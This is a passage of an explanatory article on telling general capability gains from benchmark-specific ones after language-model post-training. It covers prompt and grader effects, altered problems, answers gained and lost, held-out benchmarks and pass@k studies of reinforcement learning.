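| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
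| Gemma 7B | 4 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 25 | 13 | 22 |

Post-training seemed to have badly damaged Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, but a little fine-tuning brought them back to the rank of their base models. It didn't do so for Gemma 7B. Fine-tuning can also expose a false gain. If a post-trained model's lead over its base model disappears once both have trained on the task, preparation for the task is enough to explain the lead.

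The study covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. All but two of its benchmarks score the likelihoods of given answers rather than answers the model writes, so the result may not extend to long written reasoning.

### The base model's score and altered problems

The size of a gain also depends on the base model's score. As Chan and colleagues warned, that score is hard to interpret, because the model's output may not be an attempt to answer.

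*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured gain from post-training can depend on the prompt. Models had 20 attempts at each problem, and one correct answer counted as solving it. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base version of Qwen3 8B solved 52.1% of problems with no solved examples in the prompt and 72.4% with them. The post-trained version solved 56.8% without examples, about 5 points more than the base version without examples and about 16 points less than the base version with them.

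On GSM8K, the larger base models scored slightly higher than their post-trained versions when both were given eight solved examples. Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% before post-training and 91.5% after. Without examples, its post-trained version scored almost 33 points below the base version, and that of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 scored 31 points below. A model that solves 96% of school maths problems with examples can probably do the arithmetic without them, so the low scores more plausibly come from a mismatch between its answers and what the test software accepts.

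The choice of grading software also changed the results. On 500 MATH problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B led by 10.8 points with a standard grader, but by 0.8 points with one better at recognising equivalent answers.

The researchers also generated the 20 attempts differently for the two versions. They started the base models' attempts from different likely first tokens and then always took the most probable next token, whereas they sampled the post-trained models' attempts at random. Even with the same method, repeated attempts may help base models more, because post-training often makes answers less varied. The study is good evidence that base models can solve more problems than their usual scores suggest, but poor evidence that post-training makes reasoning worse. Post-training helped small models a great deal, raising the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH problems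 from 29.0% to 67.2%.

Altered problems can test whether a gain comes from a reusable method. Researchers change a benchmark problem so that its familiar solution no longer works, then compare the gain on the original and altered versions. Here are two invented cases:

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 30% |
| Post-trained, learned the method | 80% | 58% |
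| Post-trained, learned the familiar solutions | 80% | 34% |

Both post-trained models gain 30 points on the original problems, but one gains 28 points on the altered problems and the other gains only 4. Both do worse on the altered problems than on the originals, so a lower score on the altered problems doesn't by itself show that a model has memorised anything.

Munjal and colleagues tested models on ordinary MATH problems and on altered ones from a set called Math-Perturb Hard. The post-trained Kimi K2 solved 94.2% of the ordinary problems and 76.3% of the altered ones, and the post-trained Llama 3 70B solved 59.8% and 22.2%. They see these drops as support for concerns about memorisation. However, the altered problems come from the hardest level of MATH, while the ordinary set covers all levels, so some of the drop probably reflects difficulty. To attribute the drop to post-training,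 we would need scores on the original versions of the same problems and a smaller drop in the base models.

### Answers gained and lost

A general gain should not come with losses in abilities the base model already had. An average score can hide such losses. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after post-training. It may have answered the same 600 correctly each time, or it may have lost 150 of them and gained 150 others.

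Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted lost and gained answers separately for nearly 30 pairs of models. On multiple-choice tests, some answers change through luck alone, so they subtract an estimate of these. With k options per question:

lost by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. With four options per question and 60% accuracy both before and after training, their product is 0.133 × 0.4, or 5.3%, so about 53 of the 150 lost answers in the example could be luck. The model should also gain the same share of answers by chance.

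The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after Meta's instruction tuning, as percentages of all questions and with chance subtracted.

| Subject | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 |
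| Total | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The model gained heavily in maths and science but lost heavily in "culture" and "knowledge", so its overall score rose by only 0.6 points. The last two labels are somewhat misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects.

The models sampled their answers, so even an unchanged model would give some different answers on a second run. One comparison suggests this effect is small. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that further training seems to have barely changed, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. The effect could be larger in an 8-billion-parameter model, but probably not large enough to explain changes of 10.8% and 11.4%.

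After post-training, a model can get a question wrong that it answered correctly before, without having lost the relevant knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that some code-trained models wrapped their answers in a program or gave a number instead of the option's letter, so the software missed them. They also think many newly correct answers come from better use of existing knowledge. When they gave coding models a chat prompt instead of solved examples, the models appeared to forget considerably more.

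Narrow training produced the most lopsided result. OpenMath2 8B, which NVIDIA made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic maths solutions, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%. Even on the maths questions, it lost 17.1% and gained 6.9%. NVIDIA had reported a score of 67.8% on MATH, compared with 51.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Trouble with lettered answers may account for many of the losses, but a user who judged the model by its MATH score would expect much broader ability than it showed here.

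Training on long written reasoning gave a better balance of gains to losses. A Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gained correct answers on 35.0% of the maths questions and lost them on 3.3%. Across all subjects, it gained 15.4% and lost 9.3%.

### Benchmarks held back during development

Even if the training mixture contains no benchmark questions, developers can fit a model to a benchmark by choosing whichever data raises the model's score. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues divided the benchmarks for Tülu 3 into two groups. They used the development group to make decisions and held back the unseen group until the recipe was finished.

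| Skill | Development benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, DROP | AGIEval |
| Maths | GSM8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |

The division was useful because Tülu 3 was trained on tasks like those in several development benchmarks. Its reinforcement learning stage used the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, along with prompts containing checkable constraints like those in IFEval, such as a minimum number of words.

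The clearest sign that a benchmark gain may not be general came from instruction following. Models scored far lower on IFEval-OOD, which sets the same type of task as IFEval but with different constraints. A model can learn to meet the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval without getting equally good at following precise instructions in general. Later work from the Allen Institute introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new constraints, and found the same problem in many other models.

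A benchmark is called unseen if developers didn't use it to choose the training recipe, but the training mixture may still contain similar questions. For example, multiple-choice practice for MMLU would also help on MMLU Pro. A benchmark also stops being unseen once developers start to use it. By the time of Olmo 3, GPQA and AGIEval were part of the Allen Institute's regular tests.

### More solvable problems or more reliable solutions

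A model can improve on unseen benchmarks just by solving more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes. To test whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable, researchers let the model before and after this training try each problem many times and report pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

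Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving 20 others. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the 80 problems but reduces it to zero on the rest of the 80.

| Attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

With one attempt the post-trained model looks far more capable. With 100, the base model solves more problems.

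*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this crossover in maths, coding and visual reasoning. In one comparison, both models had many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a maths competition. The base model solved 23, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those and no others.

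They also scored the trained model's answers under the base model and found low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own more probable answers. Reinforcement learning had apparently concentrated probability on solutions that the base model already favoured. SFT on solutions from a stronger reasoning model, by contrast, made additional problems solvable. On this view, most reinforcement learning at the time elicited abilities the model already had, and new abilities had to come from outside the model.

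One weakness of the argument is that allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would be right at least once on about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found that the base models had usually produced at least one valid solution. Wen, Liu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 even with very many attempts. This result depends on how well the judging model can spot errors, but it removes much of the base model's apparent advantage.

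Longer training gave further evidence against the pessimistic view. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic and instruction following. The trained model often succeeded on some logic tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt, including one type of task absent from the training data. In maths, where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts often grew little or not at all. The starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

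Invented tasks give the strongest evidence, because pretraining can't have covered them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of made-up functions on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two. SFT on the model's own correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. The model already knew each function, so the new skill was combining them. This is a modest new capability, but much of mathematics and programming consists of combining known steps.

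The way reinforcement learning gets its signal helps explain the disagreement. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts in training, there is only about a 0.16% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Training therefore tends to make the model more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves. But training on easier versions of a hard problem, or giving credit for partial solutions, can lead it to solutions it would almost never have found alone. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it initially failed on every attempt. Rewards for passing some of the tests got training started, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the puzzles.

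Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) also report a large gain without quite settling whether it is new capability, as with the gap that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found between SmolLM3's base and post-trained models. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, they first improved a larger model with reinforcement learning, then used it to train a smaller one by combining SFT with distillation, in which the larger model scores each token that the smaller one writes. The smaller model, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, rose from an average of about 19% to 43.8% on seven maths and science benchmarks, slightly ahead of the 14-billion-parameter teacher before its reinforcement learning. These scores are based on single attempts, so they don't show how many of the problems the base model could have solved with more tries.

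Even many failed attempts can't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. If the model fails 1,024 times, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. The difference between a tiny chance and none matters mainly to someone deciding whether to spend money on further post-training or on a better base model.

### What a general claim requires

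Each of these comparisons rules out a different explanation of a higher score.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Search the mixture for copies and paraphrases of test questions | The model saw the answers |
| Fine-tune the base and post-trained models on the same task data | The mixture gave more practice for this test |
| Score both models on the same questions in another format | The model learned the answer format |
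| Compare gains on original and altered problems | The model learned particular solutions |
| Run benchmarks that played no part in choosing the recipe | The developers fitted the recipe to the test |
| Count gained and lost answers by subject | Gains in one area hide losses in another |
| Allow many attempts and check the reasoning | The model became more reliable at problems it could already solve |

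A developer who claims a general gain needs all of these except the last, which is needed only for the stronger claim that post-training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The base model should always get a good prompt with solved examples, and a grader that accepts its way of writing answers.

If held-out multiple-choice responses gain much more likelihood than the rest of the training mixture, a higher MMLU score may not reflect a general gain in capability. Researchers can then compare how much the correct answer gains over the wrong ones in each format. If the correct letter gains 2 nats more than the wrong letters, but the full text of the correct answer gains only 0.1 nats more than the texts of the wrong ones, post-training has mostly taught the model to choose letters. If both differences are large, the model has probably learned something about the answers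 themselves.

The total gain is a poor substitute for the other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by their perplexity on recent Wikipedia pages, Stack Exchange posts and arXiv papers, then by their benchmark scores after giving each model the same preparation. The two rankings agreed well for base models (average τ of 0.78) but less well for post-trained models (0.51), because instruction tuning often raises benchmark scores while lowering the probability the model assigns to ordinary text.

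Moving closer to a better model's answers doesn't guarantee improvement either. Acikgoz and colleagues took a small model that reinforcement learning had raised to 38.5% accuracy and trained it to match a teacher that scored about 42%. Its predictions kept moving closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy fell to 28.4%. They measured the distance on the small model's own answers, whereas a likelihood gain on a mixture is measured on the dataset's answers. Even so, a model could similarly become better at predicting GPT-4o's solutions in a dataset while solving fewer problems itself.
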